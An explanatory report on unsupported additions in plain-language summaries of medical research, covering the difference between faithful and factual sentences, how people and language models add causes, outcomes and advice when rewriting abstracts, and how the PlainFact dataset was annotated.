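# Unsupported additions in plain-language summaries of medical research

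## What a plain-language summary is and what counts as an unsupported addition

A plain-language summary is a rewrite of a research abstract or paper for readers without medical training. Journals and research organisations publish them so that patients, carers and others can follow results that otherwise appear only in technical prose. The writer may be a person or a language model, an AI system that generates text. Writing a summary involves cutting statistics, replacing jargon and usually adding some material, such as an explanation of what a disease is or how doctors normally treat it. Sometimes the summary also contains a cause, a benefit or a piece of advice that appears nowhere in the original.

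An unsupported addition is information in the summary that the source neither states nor implies, even if it is true. The source is the text that the summary is checked against, which in this report is the scientific abstract unless stated otherwise.

### Abstracts, trials and reviews

An abstract is the short technical summary at the start of a research paper. *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of summaries written by language models, uses abstracts as source texts because they are always publicly available and typically contain the key results.

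The abstracts in that study describe randomized trials, in which researchers assign participants by chance to two or more groups. Each group gets a different treatment, or one group gets a placebo, a dummy treatment with no medicine in it. Assigning participants by chance tends to make the groups similar at the start, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment.

One trial rarely settles a medical question, so researchers conduct systematic reviews. They set their criteria in advance, search for all the studies that meet them, and work out what those studies show together. Cochrane's *What are systematic reviews?* gives the example question "Does treatment X help people with disease Y?" Cochrane is a not-for-profit international network, founded in 1993, and the systematic reviews it publishes are called Cochrane reviews. Its reviews of treatments rest mainly on randomized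 trials, which *Chapter I* of the Cochrane handbook (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024) calls the most robust design for comparing the effects of treatments.

Every Cochrane review has an abstract and a plain-language summary. The abstract can be up to 1,000 words long and gives effect sizes with their confidence intervals, which show the statistical uncertainty. *Chapter III* of the same handbook (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026) requires everything in the abstract to appear in the main body of the review. The plain-language summary can be up to 850 words long and omits the confidence intervals. *Template and guidance for writing a Cochrane Plain language summary* (Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, 2022) shows how much the wording can change, even in a title. "Hydrosurgical debridement versus conventional surgical debridement for acute partial-thickness burns" becomes a question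 about whether surgery with a high-pressure water jet works better than ordinary surgery for severe burns.

### Who writes the summaries and who reads them

Researchers often write the summary themselves. Cochrane has also hired specialist writers. Three of them, Pitcher, Mitchell and Hughes, produced more than 160 summaries, and needed about five hours to get to know a review and finish a first draft. Outside Cochrane, the plain language summary of publication, a newer kind of article, has grown quickly since 2020. Open Pharma's *PLSP playbook*, which came out of a working group of journal publishers, describes it as a standalone, peer-reviewed summary of a peer-reviewed article. Medical writers may help draft these summaries, and research sponsors may pay for them.

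Language models now write some plain-language summaries. In *ChatGPT-4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain-Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker compared the model with researchers in a blinded randomized trial. They did so because existing summaries are generally hard to read and follow Cochrane's guidelines unevenly. In a position statement on AI in evidence synthesis, Flemyng (2025) permits authors to use AI and asks them to declare it where it makes or suggests judgements, including in plain-language summaries. Readers can also paste an abstract into a chatbot themselves, a use that Joseph and colleagues tried to imitate with simple, everyday prompts.

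Cochrane intends plain-language summaries for people with a health condition, carers, healthcare workers and policy makers, some of whom will read them in a second language or in translation. For a British audience, Pitcher and colleagues suggest a reading age of around 11. These readers may not know what a systematic review is. In earlier guidance, Cochrane (2017) warned that people do not always realise that the results come from many studies, and that some assume the review authors carried out the studies themselves. To prevent that mistake, a writer has to explain what a review is, and the abstract is unlikely to contain the explanation.

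### Faithful and factual

A sentence in a summary is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true according to medical knowledge, whether or not the source contains it. Fang, Dai and Karimi (2024), in *Understanding Faithfulness and Reasoning of Large Language Models on Plain Biomedical Summaries*, make this distinction for medical text, defining faithfulness as consistency with the source article and factuality as consistency with outside knowledge.

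An invented abstract makes the difference easier to see. Amlodipine is a real and common medicine for high blood pressure, but the trial is made up:

> We randomly assigned 120 adults with high blood pressure to amlodipine 5 mg or placebo once daily for eight weeks. The primary outcome was systolic blood pressure. Mean systolic pressure fell by 12 mmHg with amlodipine and by 3 mmHg with placebo (difference 9 mmHg, 95% confidence interval 5 to 13). Two participants in each group had ankle swelling. We conclude that amlodipine reduces systolic blood pressure and does not cause ankle swelling.

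Five sentences that might turn up in a plain-language summary of it fall into four cells.

| | Factual (true in medicine) | Not factual (false in medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** (the abstract supports it) | "Blood pressure fell more in people who took amlodipine than in people who took a dummy pill." | "Amlodipine does not cause ankle swelling." |
| **Not faithful** (the abstract does not support it) | "High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms." "Amlodipine lowers the risk of stroke in people with high blood pressure." | "Eight weeks of amlodipine cures high blood pressure for good." |

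A faithful summary can still be false, as in the top right cell, because abstracts contain mistakes and overstatements. Ankle swelling is a well-known side effect of amlodipine, and a trial with 60 people in each group is too small to rule it out. A writer who faithfully restates the trial's conclusion in plain English therefore repeats its error.

The bottom left cell contains sentences that a doctor would accept but that a reader can verify only with external information, meaning knowledge from outside the abstract. Fang and colleagues call this content "factual hallucination", an awkward name for something that is often harmless. A doctor would reject the claim of a cure, in the bottom right cell, and the abstract doesn't support it either. That claim is also the only one of the five that could lead someone to stop a treatment they need.

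All unsupported additions belong in the bottom row, but so do other things, such as distortions. If the summary gave the length of the trial as eight months, that would be a distortion of something in the abstract rather than an addition.

### True in medicine, and found in this study

A claim can be medically correct and still misreport what a particular study found. The stroke sentence is correct as a general statement about amlodipine. But "The study found that amlodipine lowers the risk of stroke in people with high blood pressure" is false, because the researchers measured blood pressure for eight weeks and did not count strokes.

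The sentence about stroke can read as a result of the trial even without the four words. It would read that way under the heading "What did we find?", which is part of Cochrane's template for summaries, but would be ordinary background in an introductory paragraph about the medicine.

Medical researchers have a standard way of dividing a trial's question into four elements, known as PICO: population, intervention, comparator and outcome. These elements help to locate unsupported additions. In the invented trial, the population is adults with high blood pressure, the intervention is amlodipine, the comparator is placebo and the outcome is systolic blood pressure. The outcome is the thing measured, which is separate from the result. Joseph and colleagues explain to their annotators that if a drug shortens headaches, the outcome is the duration of headache and the shortening is the result. Cochrane's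 handbook (2024) describes how review authors use the same four elements to decide which studies to include. The stroke sentence adds an outcome, while other additions widen the population or leave out the comparator.

The model Llama-2 made an unsupported addition when it summarized an abstract from the collection of Joseph and colleagues. The abstract described a study that aimed to determine whether the medicine raloxifene prevents the harm that diabetes does to the skeleton in diabetes-prone rats. The summary said that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones". The annotator marked this as not factual because the study set out to test *if* the medicine does so. This reason concerns only what the abstract supports and leaves open whether raloxifene protects the bones of people with diabetes. The summary also omits the rats, so it changes the population as well as the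 strength of the claim.

A second case from the same collection is harder to classify. An abstract reported that morphine injected into the joint relieved the pain of knee osteoarthritis as well as a steroid did, with fewer side effects. GPT-4 ended its summary by saying, in effect, that if granny or grandpa has this pain, a morphine injection could help them better. The annotator called this "definitely not factual or good advice to give" but conceded that the information in it was "technically true". The label "not factual" combines a judgment about the facts with a judgment about the advice. A recommendation depends on the patient, the alternatives and how much weight a person gives to each risk, so it can be bad even if every fact behind it is right, and the two-by-two table has no cell for that case. Cochrane tells writers of treatment summaries not to make recommendations about whether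 anyone should use the treatment.

Attributing a finding to the study can also turn a false sentence into a true one. "Amlodipine does not cause ankle swelling" is faithful to the paper but false. "In this study, as many people had swollen ankles on the dummy pill as on amlodipine" is also faithful, but it is true. The main difference is that the second sentence is limited to what the trial observed.

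### Two views of added content

Researchers disagree about whether added content is a fault. The disagreement comes partly from the two fields that plain-language summarization draws on.

Researchers working on automatic summarization judge a summary against its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles and counted a summary as hallucinated if the article did not support every part of it. Paraphrases were allowed, as was anything a reader could infer from the article. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that is not in it. For an article about the choice of a candidate for mayor of London, a model produced an intrinsic hallucination by describing Sadiq Khan, a rival candidate in the article,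 as a former mayor. A summary that dated the election to 2016 contained an extrinsic hallucination because the article did not mention the year, even though the date was correct and also appeared in the journalist's own summary.

A "hallucination" in this literature can be true, and Maynez and colleagues don't consider every hallucination bad. They report that the field had no consensus on whether to tolerate correct additions, and they favor tolerating them when background knowledge makes the summary better and the result is factual.

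Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, studied news articles that professional editors had rewritten for schoolchildren, and treated added definitions, explanations and clarifications as a normal part of simplifying text. In one article, scientists examine the arteries of Egyptian mummies. The simplified version adds that an artery is a tube that moves blood through the body, and that the artery could show whether the person had been healthy. The definition would fit any article that mentions arteries, while the second addition draws a conclusion from this particular story. Wu, Sheffield and colleagues (2023), in *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion*, treat such additions as answers to questions that the text implicitly raises. They criticise the view of simplification as translation from hard English into easy English, because translation leaves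 no room for new content.

The simplifiers' case is strong for definitions, because a summary that isn't allowed to explain "placebo" is of little use to someone who has never met the word. Their case is weaker for additions that interpret. In another of the school articles, about a girl who attends two schools each year, the editor added that switching between schools makes it more difficult to learn. This helps a young news reader connect two facts, but it is also a causal claim, and a similar claim in a summary of a medical trial would need evidence.

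In Cochrane's guidance, Pitcher and colleagues tell writers not to add any new information to the summary, but their template asks for a brief explanation of what causes the condition and how doctors treat it. Much of this conflict disappears if the source is the full review rather than its abstract. A full Cochrane review has a background section that describes the condition, so it can support a sentence about the cause that the abstract doesn't. The guidance also encourages writers to look up definitions on health-service and patient-organisation websites, which suggests that definitions don't count as new information. The choice of source affects research too. Fang and colleagues checked summaries against the title, author names, abstract and first section of each article, so they could count a background sentence as faithful even if a comparison with the abstract alone would flag it.

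### Source simplification and elaborative explanation

*PLAINQAFACT* (You and Guo, 2025) divides sentences in medical summaries into two types. A source simplification only restates the source in easier words, while an elaborative explanation adds content from outside the source, usually to help the reader understand. Annotators checked whether each sentence contained anything that the abstract did not mention, paraphrase or imply. One sentence explained that gout comes from crystals that form in the joints when there is too much uric acid in the blood. The annotators labeled it elaborative because nothing in the abstract corresponded to it. They labeled as simplification a sentence saying that the review looked at whether the choice of antibiotic affected treatment failure and fever.

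The labels apply to whole sentences, and a sentence can mix information from the source with new information. One summary described blood pressure drugs as a treatment for acute events in the heart or brain, "such as heart attack or stroke". The abstract covered the use of these drugs in acute cardiovascular events, but the sentence was still labeled as needing external information. Joseph and colleagues had their annotators highlight the added words themselves, which separates a short gloss in brackets from the finding next to it. They also counted some rewordings as additions. When a model replaced "third molars" with "wisdom teeth", the annotator recorded the change as a correct explanation, though others might consider it a synonym. Trained annotators often disagree about such sentences.

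A source simplification can misstate the source, and an elaborative explanation can be right or wrong. Statements of the same type can also differ in how much is at stake. "High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms" and "Amlodipine lowers the risk of stroke in people with high blood pressure" are both factual elaborative explanations, but only the second credits the drug with a benefit the trial did not measure.

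## How rewriting an abstract adds explanations, causes and outcomes

An unsupported addition can enter a summary in at least five ways. The writer may explain a term or include details from the full paper that the abstract leaves out. A language model may have learned to simplify from example texts that contain extra material. People and models may also present two separate facts as cause and effect, or turn a research question into a finding, a claim about more people, or advice.

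Comparing a summary with its abstract shows what changed but seldom why, so most explanations of how an addition arose are inferred from the wording. Stronger evidence comes from a few experiments in which researchers changed the abstract or the instructions and examined the resulting summaries.

### Explaining a term

One trial in the collection of Joseph and colleagues tested "botulinum toxin for neck pain in chronic whiplash syndrome". GPT-4 kept the word "whiplash" in its summary, which a lay reader might not know, and explained it in brackets as "an injury that happens if your head jerks hard". The annotator noted that this explanation was not in the abstract and accepted it as factual.

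GPT-4 added an explanation when asked for simple language, without being asked to define anything. Joseph and colleagues tested a prompt with the instruction "Always define words the reader may not know", but they did not use it for the final collection. The prompts they used were written as if by a parent who wanted help summarizing the passage for a fifth grader, a child of about ten.

People add more than definitions when they simplify a text. Srikanth and Li looked for additions in 1,042 news articles that editors had rewritten for young readers. Software picked out 6,207 sentences with no close match in the original article. Annotators checked 4,178 of them and confirmed that 1,299 contained new content. They also rated how closely each addition depended on the story. Fewer than a third (406) had a low rating, like the sentence explaining that a treaty is a deal between two countries.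 The largest group (470) had a high rating because those sentences interpreted the particular story.

A definition can also be wrong. In one of the simplified articles, the definition of natural selection was that "animals that can change will survive", which confuses change in a population over generations with change in an individual animal.

A definition of a medical term can contain a health claim. GPT-4 summarized a trial of dietary advice, part of which concerned a gene linked to heart health, and described folate as a vitamin "which is good for heart health". The abstract mentions cardiovascular health and the importance of getting enough folate, so the description has some basis, but it states a general benefit where a reader expects a definition. "Folate is a vitamin found in green vegetables" would have explained the word without claiming any effect.

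### Using the full paper

A human author usually knows more about a study than the abstract contains. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) paired Cochrane abstracts with plain-language summaries written by the review's author or editor, who can draw on the whole review. Details from the rest of the review look like additions to someone who compares the summary with the abstract alone.

An abstract can leave out much of what is in the paper. The raloxifene sentence in the previous section is based on *Raloxifene Prevents Skeletal Fragility in Adult Female Zucker Diabetic Sprague-Dawley Rats* (Hill Gallant, Gallant and colleagues, 2014), whose abstract contains the sentence "Raloxifene improves bone material and mechanical properties independent of bone mineral density." A summary writer might turn this into "Doctors already give raloxifene to women whose bones have weakened after the menopause,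 and it makes bone tougher without making it denser." The abstract does not mention these women, but the paper's introduction does, so the writer has only taken information from elsewhere in the paper.

A summary could also take a result from the full paper. According to the abstract, type 2 diabetes was less common in the rats that received raloxifene. The results section reports that none of the 12 treated rats became diabetic, compared with four of the 12 that received injections without the drug. This difference was statistically significant in one test but not in another. A summary with these figures would be more informative than one based on the abstract alone, but a strict comparison with the abstract would flag them as unsupported.

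Some of the information missing from the abstract makes raloxifene look less promising. In their discussion, Hill Gallant and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which the drug did not improve blood sugar control in postmenopausal women with type 2 diabetes. Mentioning that trial would make a summary less likely to mislead, but it would count as another unsupported addition if the summary were checked only against the abstract.

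The same thing happens on a smaller scale when researchers compare single sentences. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) examined sentence pairs from Newsela, the collection of simplified news articles that Srikanth and Li also used. Newsela's editors had rewritten whole articles, so some information that seemed new in a simplified sentence could have come from a neighboring sentence in the original. Comparisons with a shorter source text generally find more additions.

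If a sentence in a summary matches the full review, the review supports it, but the summary's writer may have found the information elsewhere. The gout explanation that You and Guo's annotators labeled as elaborative might have come from the review's background section, a health website or the writer's own knowledge.

A model given only the abstract doesn't have access to the rest of the paper, but its training data may have included the paper or a summary of it. Joseph and colleagues tried to make this less likely by leaving out abstracts that already had human-written plain-language summaries in PubMed, a database of medical literature.

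### Learning from examples that already contain additions

Some models learn simplification from pairs of texts, one complex and one simple. Training makes the simple text a more probable output for the complex one. If the simple text contains a fact that the complex text lacks, training makes that fact more probable too. The pair doesn't show that a human writer looked the fact up or took it from another page. The model may therefore learn to add information without having a reliable source for it.

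To find out how often such pairs contain additions, Devaraj and colleagues sorted the differences between complex and simple sentences into three categories. An insertion adds information, as when the simple version of a sentence about a trip adds "to Alaska". A deletion removes information, as when "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it". A substitution changes information, as when the number of cats in a shelter changes from 100 to 200.

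Each pair received a separate label in each category:

- Level 0: no change, or a trivial one.
- Level 1: a nontrivial change that preserves the main idea.
- Level 2: a change that does not preserve the main idea.
- Level −1: gibberish.

Devaraj and colleagues call all of these changes "errors" for brevity, though a level 1 insertion could be a helpful explanation.

Three crowd workers labeled each pair, and the majority label was final. In the Newsela test set, 20.2% of pairs had a level 1 insertion and 11.1% had a level 2 insertion, or 31.3% in total. In Wikilarge, which matches sentences from English Wikipedia with sentences from Simple English Wikipedia, the figures were 6.3% and 0.3%, or 6.6% in total. In one level 2 insertion from Newsela, the editor changed the description of a street from "a hotbed of dissent" to "a place where protest marches are held", although people can dissent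 without marching.

Neither collection is medical, so these percentages do not apply to plain-language summaries of trials. But they do show that human-written reference texts, which researchers use as models of good simplification, can contain a lot of material that is not in the sentences they are paired with.

There is less evidence that models imitate the additions in their training examples. Devaraj and colleagues trained T5, an early language model that is small by current standards, on each collection. It made level 1 or level 2 insertions in 16.6% of its Newsela outputs and 2.4% of its Wikilarge outputs, as one would expect if it had learned from its examples to add information. But the researchers produced the Newsela outputs by random sampling and the Wikilarge outputs by searching for highly probable text. Random sampling can itself make a model's output depart from its source,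 so the training pairs may not account for the whole difference. Two older systems, Dress and EditNTS, made slightly fewer insertions on Newsela than on Wikilarge, though they also produced much more gibberish on Newsela.

Srikanth and Li trained GPT-2, another early language model, more directly on additions. They used simplified articles and the additions that their annotators had confirmed, then had the model write new ones. One passage was about smoking in Philadelphia, where a city health official had said that smoking is more common among poor people. The human editor had added the explanation that poverty makes it hard to relax. In one attempt, GPT-2 instead wrote that the official "said the study showed" a large difference between the city's poorest and richest people. The passage contained no such comparison. GPT-2 had written a sentence in the form of an explanation, but it had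 invented the finding and attributed it to a real person.

Devaraj and colleagues also looked at ten outputs from a medical system. Its developers had trained BART, a model of the same generation as T5, on paragraphs from Cochrane abstracts and their plain-language summaries. Five of the ten outputs contained an insertion, and one of those was at level 2. The sample is tiny, and a single annotator, a linguistics student who was also a co-author, did the labeling. But one of the examples shows clearly how a model can change a medical conclusion:

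- **Original:** "There was no difference in operating time or perioperative complication rates."
- **Model's version:** There was "not enough evidence to determine if there was an important difference".

The model replaced the original's result with a judgment about the strength of the evidence. Devaraj and colleagues classify this as an insertion in one place and a substitution in another, and both descriptions fit, because the model removed one claim and added a different one. The model's version might be closer to the truth, since a study that finds no difference may be too small to detect one, but the original does not make that claim. The model's wording resembles the cautious phrasing of many Cochrane summaries, and the model may have learned it from them, but Devaraj and colleagues did not trace its source.

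People now mostly ask a general-purpose chatbot for a summary without giving it example pairs. Joseph and colleagues used GPT-4 in this way, and it still added information. Such models are trained on a great many popular explanations, which could have a similar effect, but this is a guess. Newer models also add claims. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, found that unsupported claims were the main failure in summaries that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from trial registry records instead of abstracts.

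### Joining separate facts into a cause

Scientific abstracts often place facts next to each other and leave the reader to connect them. In a plain-language version, the writer may connect them with "so", "because" or "leads to". These words help the text flow, but they can also add a claim that the abstract didn't make.

Joseph and colleagues give an example from an abstract about laparoscopic pyeloplasty, a keyhole operation for a blockage where urine leaves the kidney. The surgeons admitted that the operation takes longer and demands skill, but wrote that "it is here to stay and represents an emerging standard of care". GPT-4 turned this into "So, they think the camera surgery is becoming the best choice", with the caveat that it may be harder to do. The word "So" presents the surgeons' opinion as a consequence of the results before it, and the annotator objected that the two are "not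 necessarily linked". "Best choice" is also stronger than "standard of care". Joseph and colleagues call this a "fuzzy" exaggeration, because some readers would accept it as ordinary simplified style.

The summary of the gene and diet trial contains a clearer mistake. In GPT-4's description, all the participants learned whether they had the risk gene, and those with the gene ate about as much folate as those without it. The summary ends with "So, knowing if they have the risk gene didn't make people eat healthier." This doesn't follow, because you would need a comparison group who weren't told their result to show whether knowing it changed what people ate. The trial did have a group that received only general advice on healthy eating, but GPT-4 left it out.

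Human editors also make unsupported additions. In the article about the girl at two schools, the original text linked her growing difficulties to passing years and harder coursework. The editor's sentence about switching between schools gave a different cause.

The best-studied case is correlation rewritten as causation. Suppose researchers find more cancer among people who drink wine. Wine may increase the risk, but having cancer may also lead people to drink more, or wine drinkers may differ from other people in other ways that affect their risk. An observational study, in which researchers record what people do without assigning it, often can't separate these explanations. Rewriting "Drinking wine is associated with cancer" as "Drinking wine increases cancer risk" changes little more than the verb, but it adds the claim that wine is the cause.

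Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, measured how often this happens in press releases. They collected 462 releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, and compared each one with its journal article. For the observational studies, they rated the main claim on a seven-point scale. Its two lowest points cover texts with no claim and texts that deny a relation. The other five, with their own example, are:

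| Strength of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Correlational | Wine "is associated with" cancer |
| Ambiguous | Wine is "linked to" cancer |
| Conditional causal | Wine "might increase" the risk |
| Can cause | Wine "can increase" the risk |
| Unconditionally causal | Wine "increases" the risk |

In 33% of 182 press releases (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%), the main claim was more strongly causal than the claim in the article. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, a later content analysis, mentions that replications with press releases from leading journals and from Dutch universities led to similar conclusions.

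Sumner and colleagues compared each press release with the article's own claim, so this rate leaves out any overstatement already in the article. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites an analysis of the 50 health studies shared most online, in which reviewers judged that 34% of the academic papers overstated the strength of their evidence for a cause. Press releases also have a different purpose from plain-language summaries, since universities issue them partly to attract attention. The British figures show that this change is common in writing about health research for the public, but the rate in summaries written for patients might be higher or lower.

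Language models also imply causes when they write headlines about correlations. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked three models to act as journalists and write a news headline for each of 1,000 abstracts about spurious correlations, which are pairs of quantities that rise and fall together with no plausible connection. GPT-4o-Mini implied a cause in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 28.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 17.5%. These figures include hedged headlines ("may be driving") as well as direct ones. For comparison, the researchers cite a rate of 22% from a separate study of press releases written by people.

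*Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study by the same group, includes some of the headlines. One abstract compared reports of UFOs over Utah with the number of American patents, and the model's headline for it began "Are UFOs Driving Innovation?" Another model output was "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power".

These results may not carry over to medical summaries. The earlier study used models that are now about two years old, and its prompt asked for something "catchy and engaging". The abstracts were also playful, and some in the larger set contained causal language. A causal headline on a subject as absurd as a meme and wind power may be a joke that no reader would believe. In a medical summary, the proposed cause is usually plausible, so a reader has less reason to doubt it.

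### Turning a question into a finding, a wider claim or advice

A summary can change a study's conclusion without adding a new topic. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) separates changes in causality from changes in certainty and generality. For example, a summary might change certainty by turning "possibly associated" into "associated", or change generality by applying a finding about older people with type 2 diabetes to everybody with diabetes. One short sentence can contain several such changes, as in the raloxifene and morphine examples.

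Hill Gallant and colleagues wanted to "determine if raloxifene prevents the negative effects of diabetes on skeletal fragility" in rats. Llama-2's rewrite instead described raloxifene as "a medicine that can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones".

In the morphine trial, the researchers called the injection "possibly a better option" than the steroid because it had fewer side effects. GPT-4 reported this fairly accurately, but then added that for "granny or grandpa" an injection "could help them better".

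| What changed | Raloxifene | Morphine |
|---|---|---|
| **Certainty** | From a question, and a benefit that needs confirmation, to something the drug "can" do | Little change: from "possibly" to "could" |
| **Species** | From rats to no species, with "medicine" suggesting people | None: the patients were people |
| **Population** | From adult female rats of a diabetes-prone strain to anyone with diabetes | From patients with knee osteoarthritis to any grandparent with osteoarthritis, in any joint |
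| **Treatment** | From daily injections under the skin to "a medicine" | From an injection into the joint to "an injection" |
| **Comparator** | Injections without the drug disappear | The steroid disappears, so "better" has nothing to refer to |
| **Outcome** | From measurements of bone toughness to "weak bones" | From equal pain relief with fewer side effects to more help |
| **Type of statement** | From the aim of a study to a general fact | From a conclusion to advice |

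The raloxifene sentence changes the abstract's certainty less than the annotator's comment suggests. The annotator objected that the study only tested *if* the drug works. That fits the stated aim, but the abstract later reports that the drug benefited the rats, and the title is even firmer. The larger problem is that the sentence omits that the study was done in rats, along with the condition that Hill Gallant and colleagues attached to any use in treatment: "if these results can be supported by future experimental and clinical studies".

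None of the treated rats became diabetic, so the researchers could not examine what raloxifene does to bone in animals that already have diabetes, a limitation they acknowledge in the full paper. The treated rats also had tougher thigh bones than the untreated rats that stayed free of diabetes. According to Llama-2's sentence, the drug stops diabetes from damaging bone, but the results could also reflect a general effect on bone or the prevention of diabetes itself. A more careful version would be: "In a study of 24 rats prone to diabetes, those given raloxifene had tougher thigh bones. Researchers still need to find out whether the drug helps people with diabetes."

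The phrase "could help them better" in the morphine example keeps the hedge but wrongly implies better pain relief. The trial found the two drugs equal for pain relief, and the advantage was in side effects. The summary also omits that the morphine was injected into the joint, which matters because morphine injected into a vein or a muscle acts on the whole body and has different risks. The mention of a fifth grader in the prompt may explain why grandparents appear in the summary, but the prompt asked only for a summary, and GPT-4 added the advice.

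Sumner and colleagues found the same kinds of change in press releases. In 40% of the 213 cases where the article, the press release or the news gave advice, the press release gave more direct or explicit advice than the article did. Of 105 releases about research on animals, cells or computer simulations, 36% claimed more about humans than the article did.

Sumner and colleagues also distinguished texts that name humans from texts that only imply them, such as "a pregnant mother's stress level affects the brain of her unborn baby". Llama-2's sentence is of the second type, because it never mentions people but readers would assume it is about them rather than rats. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* that model summaries of research often widen a claim in this way, by leaving out the details that limit it.

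### Experiments on why claims grow stronger

Few studies test why writers or models overstate. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* suggests that most exaggeration in press releases is unintended and comes from the wish to be "impactful, clear and accessible". This explanation is plausible and would also fit plain-language summaries, but it is the researchers' belief, and they did not measure it.

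In their smaller study, Carro and colleagues repeated the headline task on 100 abstracts with a prompt that wrongly described the finding as causal. All three models then wrote more causal headlines. The increase was largest for GPT-4o-Mini, at 17%, and moderate for the other two. A user's own belief can therefore lead a model to add a cause. If an abstract describes only a correlation and someone asks a chatbot how the drug prevents the disease, the chatbot may explain the mechanism they assumed.

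Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, varied the abstract instead. They used 30 abstracts that described a cancer treatment favorably even though the trial had found no statistically significant benefit on its main outcomes, a practice known as spin. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin. Yun and colleagues had 22 models summarize both versions for a fifth grader, then had three models rate from 0 to 10 how beneficial the treatment seemed.

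The ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher, depending on the rating model, when the summary came from the abstract with spin. Both versions of the abstract describe the same trial, so the difference must come from how they present it. That includes the choice of results as well as the wording, because some of the neutral versions restored findings missing from the original abstracts. The raters were models, and lay readers might react less or more strongly.

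Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the summaries added exaggeration or only repeated the spin in the abstracts. In one trial, the authors concluded that a breast cancer drug was "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the neutral version said it was "not more effective". A plain-language summary that repeats the authors' conclusion gives readers too favorable a picture of the drug, but it adds nothing unsupported, so comparing it with the abstract would not reveal the problem.

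## How annotators decide whether a sentence needs external information

To count unsupported additions, researchers first need people to identify the sentences that contain them. You and Guo had annotators do this for PlainFact, a dataset of 200 Cochrane summaries and their abstracts. The annotators read 2,740 summary sentences and decided whether each contained information that was missing from the abstract. Two trained annotators often disagreed about the same sentence.

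### The PlainFact procedure

The summaries came from CELLS, a large collection of abstracts paired with plain-language summaries by the same authors. You and Guo scored Cochrane summaries with three readability formulas and kept the 200 most readable. One of the formulas, Flesch-Kincaid, estimates a US school grade from word and sentence length. Even in these 200 summaries, the average sentence scored above grade 12, the last year of high school. Sentences with added content scored about the same as the rest (12.5 against 12.4).

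Four freelancers did the labeling. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in biomedical sciences and some experience of fact-checking, and each had passed a screening test. They worked in a spreadsheet that placed a summary sentence next to the whole abstract, with every sentence of the abstract numbered. Two annotators independently answered three questions about each summary sentence:

1. Does it contain external information? (Yes or no.)
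2. What is its role? (One of: definition, background, example, method or result, other.)
3. Which sentences of the abstract is it related to? (Their numbers, or "external" if there are none.)

A third annotator settled disagreements. Sentences with a final "yes" to the first question counted as elaborative explanations, and those with a "no" counted as source simplifications. Nobody checked whether the sentences were true. You and Guo assumed they were because the review authors had written them, but concede that authors make mistakes.

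The written definitions of "yes" and "no" do not cover information that the abstract implies but does not state. "Yes" is for information "not explicitly mentioned, paraphrased, or implied in the scientific abstract", and "no" is for information "explicitly stated or closely paraphrased" from it. Suppose an abstract describes a trial in women aged 70 to 85, and the summary says the participants were past the menopause. The abstract only implies this, so neither answer fits. An annotator who relies on the first definition will answer "no", and one who relies on the second will answer "yes".

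### More results than definitions

In the final labels, 1,213 of the 2,740 sentences (44%) were elaborative. For 796 of those (66%), the annotators found no related sentence in the abstract. The other 417 had a related sentence but added information that it didn't contain, like the sentence about blood pressure drugs that added "such as heart attack or stroke".

| Role of the sentence | Elaborative | Simplification | Share elaborative |
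|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 533 | 329 | 62% |
| Definition | 82 | 44 | 65% |
| Example | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| Method or result | 512 | 1,107 | 32% |
| Other | 76 | 44 | 63% |
| All | 1,213 | 1,527 | 44% |

Definitions are the easiest additions to defend, but they make up only 7% of the elaborative sentences. The true number is probably higher, because each sentence could have only one role. For example, Cochrane's *Treatment for eyes that drift upwards* describes one trial as comparing "surgical weakening of an eye muscle (superior rectus recession)" with and without an extra stitch. The sentence explains the technical term in plain words, but its obvious role is "method or result".

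The 512 elaborative sentences about methods or results are more surprising, since a summary is supposed to take its results from the review. The label is also odd because You and Guo's instructions define this role as "details about the methodology or results described in the scientific abstract", so a sentence in this group should both come from the abstract and go beyond it.

Some of these sentences probably add one detail to a result in the abstract. But at least 95 of the 512 had no related sentence there, because only 417 elaborative sentences of any kind had one.

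Many of the new details may come from the full review. According to the plain-language summary of Cochrane's *Surgery for obesity*, most participants were women, and their average ages ranged from the early 30s to the early 50s. The abstract contains neither fact. The summary also divides the participants into 1,496 who had surgery and 302 who did not, where the abstract gives only the total of 1,798. Nothing suggests that these details are wrong, but they can be checked only in the review and the reports of its 22 trials. A medical textbook would define obesity but would not contain these details.

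Some of the 512 labels may also be mistakes. An abstract can have twenty dense sentences, and an annotator who overlooks the relevant one will answer yes. An annotator seems to have done this in at least one published case.

### Five disputed sentences

You and Guo randomly picked one disputed sentence from each of five batches of annotations. They published both annotators' answers, the final verdict and a short reason for it. The verdict was that four of the five sentences needed external information.

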